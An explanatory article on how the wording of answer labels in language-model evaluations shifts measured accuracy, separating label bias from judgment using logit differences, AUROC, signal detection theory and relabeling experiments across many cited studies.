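# How the wording of answer labels changes what language model experiments measure

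## What is an answer label, and how can it change a score?

An answer label is the word, letter or symbol that a language model must output to answer a test question, such as "yes" or "no", "true" or "false", or "A" or "B". Researchers use these labels to test whether a model can tell true statements from false ones, notice interference with its own workings, or grade another model's work. A computer can score one-word answers automatically. But "yes" is also an ordinary word with its own meaning and frequency, and a model may favor it for reasons unrelated to the question. The score then reflects both the ability being tested and the model's tendency to output that word.

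### From a prompt to an answer

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes an internal state (a long list of numbers) for each token's position. Each state can depend only on the text up to that position. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. From that state the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, including "yes" and "no" but also unrelated tokens such as "bathtub" and the comma.

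The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. An experimenter can then read the answer the model writes, or compare the scores of the permitted labels without generating any text. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used both methods on the same multiple-choice questions.

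With two labels, the comparison comes down to one number, the logit difference:

D = logit("yes") − logit("no")

Both probabilities have the same denominator, so D is also the logarithm of their ratio, and the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. If D is 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no". The sign of D shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly.

A large change in D can be hard to see in the probability when the probability is close to zero. For example, when D rises from −6 to −4, the odds increase more than sevenfold, but the probability rises only from 0.2% to 1.8%. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), an experiment on moral judgments, found that the model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 0.1 in 59% of the examples.

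"Yes" with and without a space in front are different tokens, and *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting response bias, adds their probabilities together. A model may put most of its probability on something other than the two labels. Laubrock left a condition out of the statistical comparisons if the two labels together got less than 30% of the probability. This seems sensible, since a preference between two words that the model would hardly ever write is weak evidence of anything.

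Commercial services also use label scores. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested services from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity that return a probability for each option. In its set-up, software handled a request automatically if the top option's probability reached 0.9 and deferred it otherwise. A bias towards one label could raise that probability to 0.9, so the software would handle a request it would otherwise have deferred.

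### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model answers correctly. It depends only on which side of zero D falls.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how D orders the cases. It considers every pair made up of one case whose right answer is "yes" and one whose right answer is "no", and is the share of those pairs in which the "yes" case has the higher D. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the "yes" cases tend to have the lower D.

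Suppose that two true statements get D values of 3.1 and 2.4, and two false ones get 1.2 and 0.6. All four values are positive, so the model answers "yes" every time and its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But AUROC is 1, because each true statement has a higher D than each false one. The cutoff of zero is too low, and any cutoff between 1.2 and 2.4 would classify all four statements correctly.

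### A simple model of a label score

It helps to separate two things that everyday speech runs together. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, call a model's internal assessment of a case its judgment, and the response it produces its verdict. A one-line model connects them:

D = g·s + b + e

Here s is the judgment, +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The factor g is how strongly the judgment affects the choice of label. The constant b is label bias, a pull towards one label that is the same in every case. The term e covers everything else that varies from case to case. It is random noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), so g and b are in units of its standard deviation.

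Suppose also that half of the cases deserve a "yes" and that the judgment is always right, so that every error comes from turning the judgment into a label. The model then gets a fraction Φ(g + b) of the "yes" cases and Φ(g − b) of the "no" cases right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its accuracy is the average of the two. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher D than a randomly chosen "no" case. The two D values differ by 2g on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC is Φ(√2·g), which does not depend on the bias b.

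| | g | b | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link, no bias | 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% | 0.92 | 84% |
| Strong link, biased | 1 | 2 | 92% | 58% | 0.92 | 84% |
| Weak link, no bias | 0.25 | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.64 | 60% |

The biased model and the weakly linked one have similarly low accuracy, but the biased model has a higher AUROC because it orders the cases as well as the unbiased model does. Subtracting 2 from every D, or equivalently counting a "yes" only when D exceeds 2, restores its accuracy to 84%. Calibration methods estimate this correction.

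The weak link cannot be repaired in this way. More seriously, we cannot tell from the accuracy and AUROC whether a model judged well but its labels only weakly reflected that judgment, or whether its judgment was weak to begin with. Suppose another model's internal evidence about each case is only +0.25 or −0.25, plus standard normal noise, and the model passes this evidence intact to the labels. Its D values have exactly the same distribution as those in the last row, so it has the same accuracy of 60% and AUROC of 0.64.

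Psychologists will recognise the set-up as signal detection theory, which separates an observer's sensitivity, d′, from the criterion, c, the point at which the observer starts to say "yes". Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, compute both from the hit rate H (how often the observer says "yes" when it should) and the false-alarm rate FA (how often it does so when it should not):

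d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z is the inverse of Φ. In the one-line model these work out as d′ = 2g and c = −b. The biased model in the table has a hit rate of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 84%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −2.

### What real models do

A study of cancer patients gives a clear example of repairable bias. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B patients' discharge summaries and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. The label for death was "NEGATIVE". With the original wording, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, but only 16% died. Accuracy was 46.9%, far below the 83.6% achievable by predicting survival for everyone, although AUROC was a respectable 0.828. A different prompt wording raised accuracy to 75.1% and AUROC to 0.858. The researchers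 then kept that wording and moved the threshold, fitting it for each type of cancer on a separate group of patients, which raised accuracy to 86.5% without changing the model's scores.

A model's bias toward one answer can be so strong that its answer hardly depends on the input. Laubrock asked open-weight models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. OLMo 2 answered "AI" for either 89% or 0% of short chat messages, depending on which option came first in the prompt.

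However, bias cannot explain some of Laubrock's results. After the training that turns it into an assistant, Qwen3-8B judged newspaper texts with a d′ of −1.01, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.24. Its scores favored "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts. Adding the same constant to every score does not change their order, so in the one-line model only a negative g can produce this result, and the fault must lie in the judgment or in how it is mapped to the labels.

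The best evidence that the link between judgment and label can be weak comes from models' internal states. Jang and colleagues had models assess proposed answers under an instruction that made "No" mean correct and "Yes" mean incorrect. The verdicts had an AUROC of only 0.617, while a linear classifier fitted to the models' internal states under the same instruction reached 0.805. In the one-line model, these scores correspond to g values of about 0.2 and 0.6. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would have concluded that the models could barely do the task.

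A model that scores poorly does not always have a hidden ability. When Zhan and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the internal states of their medical model, it beat the model's own answers by only 0.011 in AUROC. Both kinds of loss can also occur together, in proportions that differ from model to model. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) measured them on CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech. For Qwen2-Audio, a better decision rule applied to the same option logits recovered 19.7 percentage points of accuracy, and reading the internal state added another 6.0. For Phi-4-MM, the gains were 7.5 and 36.8 points.

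The one-line model simplifies by giving "yes" and "no" cases the same amount of noise. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions tested, with scores varying more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The table's exact percentages depend on equal noise, but adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged even when the noise is unequal.

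A change of wording can change both g and b, though in practice b seems to change more. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests, and found that the type of system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's request) affected the models' willingness to refuse much more than their ability to tell the requests apart. In Laubrock's experiment, reversing the order of the two options shifted c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. The shift in d′ is small but not zero, so an experimenter who changes the labels should not assume that only the bias has changed.

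### Where label bias comes from

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of the problem for longer answers. A person taking a multiple-choice test picks from the list, while a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. Their example asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the choices are "whirlpool bath", "puddle" and two kinds of cup. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which expresses the right idea but is not on the list. This can leave "whirlpool bath" with less probability than "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition because different wordings of one idea compete for a fixed amount of probability.

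*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from synonyms can change the model's choice only when the probability outside the listed options is larger than the gap between the top two. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, only 0.15 remains for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up would reach 0.40 and still lose.

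Short labels such as "yes" and "no" leave less room for synonyms, but a model still starts out favoring one over the other. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether the more common label word is favored in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Among 14 cases in which one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, frequency predicted the direction of the bias in 7, the same as chance. So b probably has to be measured for each model and pair of labels rather than estimated from word frequencies.

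### Four ways to change the labels

Experimenters who suspect a label effect usually change the labels and run the test again. They can change the labels in quite different ways, and the results are easy to misread if these are confused. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) describes several of these ways for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

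The mildest change is to replace the labels with another meaningful pair, such as "true" and "false" instead of "yes" and "no". The question and the meaning of the answer stay the same, but b changes, and g may change somewhat.

Arbitrary labels have no prior connection to the task. For example, the prompt might use "cat" to mean that the sentence follows and "dog" to mean that it does not. The model must learn from the prompt which word stands for which answer and connect its judgment to that word, which is called binding. Poor binding lowers g, so a model gets a low score even if its judgments are correct. The bias b may also be nonzero, since the model may find "cat" likelier than "dog" whatever its judgment. A second run with the two words swapped can cancel this bias. If D is always the logit of "cat" minus that of "dog", the swap flips the sign of g·s and leaves b unchanged, so half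 the difference between the two runs gives g·s without b. This works as long as the model binds equally well in both runs.

With reversed labels, the experimenter uses words against their ordinary meaning, as in "no" for a sentence that does follow. Jang and colleagues did this when they used "No" for correct. The instruction conflicts with the word's ordinary meaning, so g may shrink, or even turn negative if the model goes by that meaning and ignores the instruction. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares these conditions using one prompt written four ways: with the symbols "foo" and "bar", with the rare words "zorp" and "quil", with the meaningful labels "animal" and "food", and with "animal" and "food" swapped.

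Randomly redefining categories differs from renaming them because it changes which items belong to each class. The idea goes back at least to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which assigned outputs to words at random to measure how much a classifier could learn without help from the language model's representations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used a related method in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They took descriptions of actions, each marked as an ethical violation or not, and shuffled the marks before training a classifier on a model's internal states. The classifier still sorted the descriptions into two groups, but the groups no longer had anything to do with ethics. Calling violations "cat" would have kept the category intact, but shuffling removes it, along with the s in the one-line model, so a model could handle its labels flawlessly and still fail the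 test.

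## How far does accuracy move when only the label words change?

When researchers change only the answer labels and keep the questions and correct answers the same, accuracy shifts by anywhere from zero to nearly 30 points. The largest shifts occur in small or old models. Some recent models hardly change any answers when the labels change, but closely related models change almost a fifth of theirs.

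### Learning a task from a few examples

In 2021, Webson and Pavlick tested models on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took sentence pairs from RTE, a standard dataset, and wrote 13 pairs of labels for the two answers. For each label pair, they trained a model on between 4 and 256 examples and measured its accuracy on new ones. The main models were ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, which its developers had already trained on many tasks written as instructions.

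Both models learned fastest with "yes" and "no". They learned more slowly with pairs of similar meaning, such as "agree" and "disagree", and this gap closed only at 256 examples. With arbitrary labels such as "cat" and "dog", their median accuracy was often below 60% even after 64 examples. Accuracy was also low when the labels were reversed. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" did.

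The labels mattered more than the question for T0, which learned faster from a prompt that asked whether the paragraph started with "the", with "yes" and "no" as labels, than from a sensible question about entailment with "cat" and "dog" as labels. People would presumably find the sensible question easier, since they would only have to learn which word means "yes" and which means "no".

These results measure learning speed, so a low score after 32 examples may reflect poor binding of labels to their meanings rather than poor judgment of entailment. Both models are also very small by current standards, and the training changed their weights, whereas most tests today state the labels in the prompt.

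### "True or False" against "Yes or No"

In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) compared two ordinary pairs of labels without any training. They gave GPT-3.5 300 school math problems from a benchmark called GSM8K, each with a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was right. Some prompts phrased this as a question ("Is the answer 18?") and others as a statement. Half of the prompt types also included an instruction to solve the problem before choosing.

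| Prompt | "True or False" | "Yes or No" | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 75.67% | 49.00% | −26.67 |
| Question, solve first | 80.33% | 80.00% | −0.33 |
| Statement | 77.00% | 62.00% | −15.00 |
| Statement, solve first | 82.33% | 87.67% | +5.34 |

An accuracy of 49% probably doesn't mean the model was guessing. The table seems to cover only problems whose proposed answer was correct, because its "True or False" figures match the ones Song and colleagues give elsewhere for those problems. If so, the right answer is always "true" or "yes", and accuracy is just the share of affirmative answers. A model that answered "yes" every time would score 100%. With "True or False", Gemma 7B, another model in the study, came close to always answering "true". It was right on 98.33% of the problems with a correct proposal and 10.00% of those with an incorrect one.

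So the 27-point drop could come from label bias, from a weaker link between judgment and label, or from both. With "True or False", GPT-3.5 correctly rejected 96.67% of the incorrect proposals. In the one-line model, this figure and the 75.67% for correct proposals give g = 1.27 and b = −0.57. There are then two extreme explanations for the 49%:

- If only the bias changed, b fell to −1.29. The model would reject 99% of incorrect proposals, and AUROC would stay at 0.96.
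- If only the link changed, g fell to 0.54. The model would reject 87% of incorrect proposals, and AUROC would drop to 0.78.

The comparison of label words has no "Yes or No" figure for incorrect proposals, so we cannot use it to determine which explanation is closer to the truth.

The instruction to solve the problem first is a better clue to the cause. Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to choose "true" or "false" before doing any working. A model that does this judges the proposal without having written out any steps, so its judgment is likely to be weak and a modest label bias can decide the answer. If it solves the problem first, it only has to compare the proposed number with the one it has already written. Its judgment is then much stronger, and the same bias changes few answers.

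GPT-3.5's score on problems with no proposed answer fits this explanation. Song and colleagues found that it solved 79.60% of them, almost exactly its score on both question prompts that had it solve the problem first. When the model wrote out its working for these prompts, the test seems to have measured its mathematical ability regardless of the labels. Solving first made the label effect smaller but did not reliably remove it, since on the statement prompts the model still scored 5 points higher with "Yes or No" than with "True or False".

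GPT-3.5's 27-point drop may also reflect a general sensitivity to prompt wording, since the labels are part of the instruction and language models can be sensitive to almost any change in a prompt. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity with the labels held fixed. The study gave 18 open-weight models 16,637 multiple-choice questions about facts and reworded only the instruction, in ways that should not matter. A more concise instruction lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by 26.5 points and raised that of Granite 3.3 8B by 14.8. A drop about as large as GPT-3.5's can therefore occur without changing the labels. To attribute a drop to the labels, an experimenter would also need to test some harmless rewordings that keep the labels the same.

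### Seven names for the same two answers

In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested more pairs of labels on typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Each option has a name and a definition. For example, the option "yes" might be defined as "A human should inspect this run." The researchers kept the definitions and changed the names in 1,200 two-option questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and the logs of AI agents.

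The table shows the results for Laya, a small open-weight model. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and accuracy on "no" cases, so a model cannot raise it by always giving the same answer.

| Labels | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| true / false | 90.1% | 0.962 |
| yes / no | 87.2% | 0.938 |
| present / absent | 85.9% | 0.945 |
| A / B | 84.2% | 0.942 |
| 1 / 0 | 83.7% | 0.942 |
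| accepted / rejected | 79.1% | 0.908 |
| positive / negative | 75.3% | 0.826 |

The best and worst label pairs differ by 14.8 points in accuracy. Part of the variation comes from the threshold. "Yes" and "no" gave higher accuracy than "1" and "0" despite a slightly lower AUROC, so "1" and "0" lost accuracy because the threshold was in the wrong place. But "positive" and "negative" lowered AUROC to 0.826, so these words also worsened the ranking of the cases. This may be because "positive" sounds like good news, while in many of these questions the "yes" option means something has gone wrong.

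Laya's accuracy fell far more on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, from 56.4% to 27.8%, when Sun and colleagues replaced the original option names with letters and left the definitions unchanged. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since an option's original name can contain information that its definition lacks.

Changing the label names affected accuracy much less in other models of the same type. Jev, a commercial model, had an average balanced accuracy between 70.9% and 71.5% whether the labels were ordinary words, neutral symbols or random strings such as "xg6a6". For a third model, Open-Jev, the averages ranged from 59.8% to 63.9%. These averages could hide differences between individual pairs, but they don't suggest that label words usually lower a model's accuracy by 15 points.

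### When the labels make no difference

*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the labels "yes"/"no" and "true"/"false". The researchers gave models simple statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and looked for directions in the models' internal states that control the answer. Adding such a direction should change "No" to "Yes" for a false statement, and removing it should change "Yes" to "No" for a true one. Changing the labels had no significant effect on how well this worked or on how many answers switched. The models were from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

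In the same work, Yu and colleagues let the models write any word, and the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention. This makes the null result more believable, because the direction apparently changed the meaning of the answer, which the model could express in different words.

Still, Yu and colleagues' result is about interventions, not accuracy, and they report it in one sentence without figures. The statements were also so easy that the models got nearly all of them right before any intervention, which left little room for a label effect. In the one-line model, a bias of 1 lowers accuracy from 99.9% to 98.9% when g is 3, but from 84% to 74% when g is 1. The loss is smaller on very hard questions, where a model is already close to guessing: when g is 0.25, accuracy falls only from 60% to 56%. Label bias should therefore lower accuracy most on questions of medium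 difficulty, and a null result on easy facts is weak evidence about those questions.

Changing the labels can also make no difference because the model fails for another reason. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The model scored below 40% whether the labels were "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", the Chinese words for yes and no, or "A" and "B". Just under half of the right answers were "yes", so a model that always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. Ding and Zhang found that the model's answers tended to revert to common sense.

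### The same score with different answers

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, so all the comparisons so far could miss such changes. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, followed individual answers. They took 60 questions, 50 of them with objectively right answers, from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. One question gives tomorrow's date as 10/16/1924 and asks for today's date. In the original prompt, the right answer, 10/15/1924, is option A. The researchers kept the options in the same order and moved each letter along by one, so that the same date became option B. They then compared the dates a model chose under the two labelings, ignoring the letters.

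GPT-4o got 39 of the 50 objective questions right both before and after the change. Yet it changed 11 of its answers. Five went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and one went from one wrong option to another. The change in accuracy is

(wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes) / number of questions

which here is (5 − 5)/50 = 0. The score of 39 also overstates how many questions the model could answer dependably. When the researchers included a third version of each question, with the options in a different order, GPT-4o got only 31 right in all three.

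We can't blame the labels for all 11 changes, because a model may answer differently when it gets exactly the same prompt twice. This can happen even at temperature zero, the setting that is meant to make a model always choose its likeliest next word. Satla and Nagaraj therefore sent the original prompt again without changing a single character, and GPT-4o changed four answers. They subtract this baseline from the effect of relabeling:

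excess = share of answers changed by relabeling − share changed by an identical repeat

For GPT-4o this is 11/50 − 4/50, or 14 percentage points. Without the repeat, an experimenter would have put the effect at 22 points.

This example is fairly weak evidence on its own. Satla and Nagaraj chose it after collecting the data, to illustrate how changes can cancel, and 11 against 4 is a small difference. A sign test, which counts the questions that changed in one comparison but not the other, gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.12, depending on how many questions changed in both. The wider results are stronger evidence, with an average excess of 6.7 points (95% interval 4.6 to 8.8) across 18 versions of mostly older models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4.

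A model's preference for particular labels did not clearly predict these changes. Satla and Nagaraj also asked models to pick from lists of arbitrary labels when any choice was acceptable, and many models strongly favored one label. Across 17 versions, the strength of this preference had a correlation of 0.04 with the excess on the reasoning questions. The interval runs from −0.26 to 0.33, so a moderate link remains possible.

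### Evidence from newer models

The best-known drop in accuracy, from 75.67% to 49.00%, comes from GPT-3.5, which Song and colleagues tested in late 2024. The other accuracy results for ordinary label words come from small models. The evidence for newer and larger models comes from tests that changed letters and from a test of agreement.

Satla and Nagaraj ran their relabeling test on two groups of newer OpenAI models. The first group, ten versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, changed 95 of 498 answers to the objective questions when the letters moved, against 26 on an identical repeat. Of these 95 changes, 26 were from right to wrong and 31 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore rose by 1 point, although 19% of the answers changed. The other group, thirteen versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and o3, changed only 2 of 644 answers, against 1 on the repeat.

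GPT-5 came out before GPT-5.1 and was far more stable, so a model's age does not explain this. The settings may, because the researchers requested temperature zero for the ten versions that changed many answers and left the temperature unset for the thirteen stable ones. Reasoning may also play a part. GPT-5 and o3 work through a problem at length before they answer, much as GPT-3.5 did when Song and colleagues told it to solve the problem first. Satla and Nagaraj did not test this explanation, and they did not give their reasoning questions to any GPT-6 or Claude model.

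*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) covers more of the current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It measures agreement on questions that have no right answer, such as what to name a cat. To see whether a model agrees more or less when the user seeks agreement, Parikh compared how often it agreed with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" Parikh then replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B" for 102 models, and varied which letter meant yes so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

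When the user fished for agreement, the models agreed 7.1 points less often with "yes" and "no" as labels, and 11.2 points less often with letters. Parikh also repeated the "yes" and "no" version on 91 models. The average effect over all of them moved only from −7.2 to −7.5 points, much less than it moved when the labels changed. The effect for a single model moved by 4 points on average, so a shift of that size in any one model would mean little.

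The new labels mattered most for models that had seemed inclined to agree. The effect fell from +32 points to +4 for MythoMax, an older open-weight model, and from +16 to 0 for Qwen2.5-72B. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning it fell from +16 to −8, which reverses the conclusion. Parikh attributes part of the older models' agreement to a habit of answering "yes". Resistance to the user's prompting was much more consistent across labels. Of the 49 models that clearly agreed less under "yes" and "no", 48 still agreed less when they answered with letters.

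## Is the model drawn to the word, its position or the verdict?

Suppose a model answers "yes" more often than it should to the prompt "Do you approve of the plan? Answer only with yes or no." This may reflect label bias, a preference for the word "yes" itself, or position bias, a preference for whichever option is listed first. It may also reflect verdict attachment, a tendency to affirm whatever a question proposes, which would be just as strong if the affirming answer were labeled "A". In an ordinary yes/no question, "yes" is the word, the first option and the affirming answer all at once, so counting the answers cannot separate the three.

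### Acquiescence in people and in models

People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect. Bhatt and Ivanova, in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, suggest that people may feel social pressure to agree with whoever is asking, or may copy the mix of answers they are used to. Language models learn from human text, so they might reasonably be expected to have the same habit.

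Braun tested five models with questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version of each question offered two descriptive options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions asked for a yes or no answer to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that it is valid?" or "Do you disagree that it is valid?" In English, switching from the neutral version to the plain yes/no version raised the number of answers equivalent to "void" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concluded that the models are biased toward "no" in English, even when "no" signals agreement.

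The last part of this conclusion depends on the "disagree" questions, for which Braun made a flawed comparison. Saying "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so a consistent model should say "no" as often as it chose "valid" in the neutral version. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers. In the neutral version, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option ("valid" or its equivalent) 2,915 times and the second option 479 times. It said "no" to the "disagree" questions 1,390 times, which is far more than 479 but less than half of the 2,915 that consistency requires.

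Braun's counts allow a better test, which is to add the share of "yes" answers when a model is asked whether it agrees to the share when it is asked whether it disagrees. A consistent model that says "yes" to 60% of the "agree" questions should say "yes" to the other 40% when asked whether it disagrees, for a total of 100%. A model drawn to the word "no" would have a total below 100%.

| Model (English questions) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
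|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% (rounded) |

Four of the five models answered "yes" too often on this test, and GPT-4o was close to even. Answers did shift toward "no" in the plain yes/no version, but the shift may come from the neutral version used for comparison. That version always listed "valid" or its equivalent first, so a bias toward the first option would have inflated that option's count.

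There is better evidence of a pull toward "no" in moral questions. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models with people on dilemmas worded in opposite ways. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a person is on an important call and their roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether to leave the call and help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both gives contradictory advice. On everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

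Cheung and colleagues distinguished this from omission bias, a preference for doing nothing that people also have but that was stronger in the models. Both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both, while the version without chat training showed neither. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments, also showed neither. This comparison covers only one family of models, and it does not show what the chat models were drawn to when they answered "no".

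### Asking each question both ways

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, aimed to separate the effects of the word, its position and the verdict. The experiment used 20 dilemmas, almost all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, on subjects such as assisted suicide, ransom payments and an overloaded lifeboat. In each one, the action with the greater overall benefit conflicts with a moral rule. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, most of them with several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The main analysis leaves out two dilemmas about a vet because several models refused to answer them.

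The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that differ in a single word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of the beneficial course, and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be how often the model sides with the beneficial course when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" expresses it. Huang combines them in two ways:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The sum z measures the model's stance, from −1 (always for the rule) to +1 (always for the greater benefit). The difference b measures how much the answer depends on the form of the question. A model that always favors the greater benefit has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so z is 1 and b is 0. A model that answers "no" to every question has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z is 0 and b is −1.

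A simpler way to read b is through the model's overall share of "yes" answers, which is (1 + b)/2 because the model answers "yes" with frequency p₊ in the first version and 1 − p₋ in the second. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a b of −0.91, so it answered "yes" only about 4.5% of the time, although the two versions called for opposite answers.

### Word or position

These prompts ended with "yes or no", so "no" was always the last option. Huang also ran every pair with "no or yes". Reversing the order leaves a pull toward a word unchanged but turns a pull toward a position into a pull toward the other word. If w is the pull toward the word "yes" and q is the pull toward whichever option comes first, then

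b("yes" first) = w + q

b("no" first) = w − q

Half the sum of the two contrasts gives w, and half their difference gives q. For Sonnet 4.5, w was −0.70 and q was −0.21:

−0.91 = −0.70 + (−0.21)

The negative q means that the model favored the last option. In the usual order, "no" came last, so position strengthened the model's preference for "no". Reversing the order would weaken that preference, changing the contrast to −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49 and raising the share of "yes" answers from 4.5% to about 25%. Position mattered even more for Claude Haiku 4.5, where it accounted for almost half of a contrast of −0.74.

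The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less reliable than the number of trials suggests. Huang's software could read a permitted answer in only 81% of the model's responses to these questions. Since each comparison needs all four versions of a question, only 43% of the planned comparisons were complete. The estimate could be wrong if the model broke the required format more often in some versions than in others. The direction of the bias is more reliable, because the word pull was again strongly negative, at −0.85, when Huang completely rewrote the questions.

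### Word or verdict

Even with the order reversed, the −0.70 could come from either the word "no" or the verdict it expresses, which is to reject what the question proposes. A yes/no test can't distinguish these explanations because the model always uses that word to give that verdict. Huang separated them by having the models answer with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompt still mentions "yes" and "no", but the model doesn't output either.

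This version varies three things: whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", which letter stands for yes, and which option comes first. That makes eight versions of each dilemma. Let Y be +1 when the model's answer means yes and −1 when it means no. Let V be +1 for "approve" and −1 for "oppose", G be +1 when one letter means yes and −1 when the other does, and O be +1 when the option meaning yes comes first and −1 when it comes last. Averaging over the eight versions gives four separate measures:

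- verdict attachment = average of Y
- stance = average of V·Y
- letter pull = average of G·Y
- position pull = average of O·Y

Swapping the letters removes any preference for "A" from the average of Y, and switching between "approve" and "oppose" removes any stance on the action. The average still reflects any tendency to affirm, because that tendency produces a "yes" in every version.

The table shows four models with their reasoning turned off. The first column gives the ordinary flip contrast with the words "yes" and "no", and the others come from the test with letters. The sign of the letter pull shows only which letter the model favored.

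| Model | Flip contrast b ("yes"/"no") | Verdict attachment | Letter pull | Position pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

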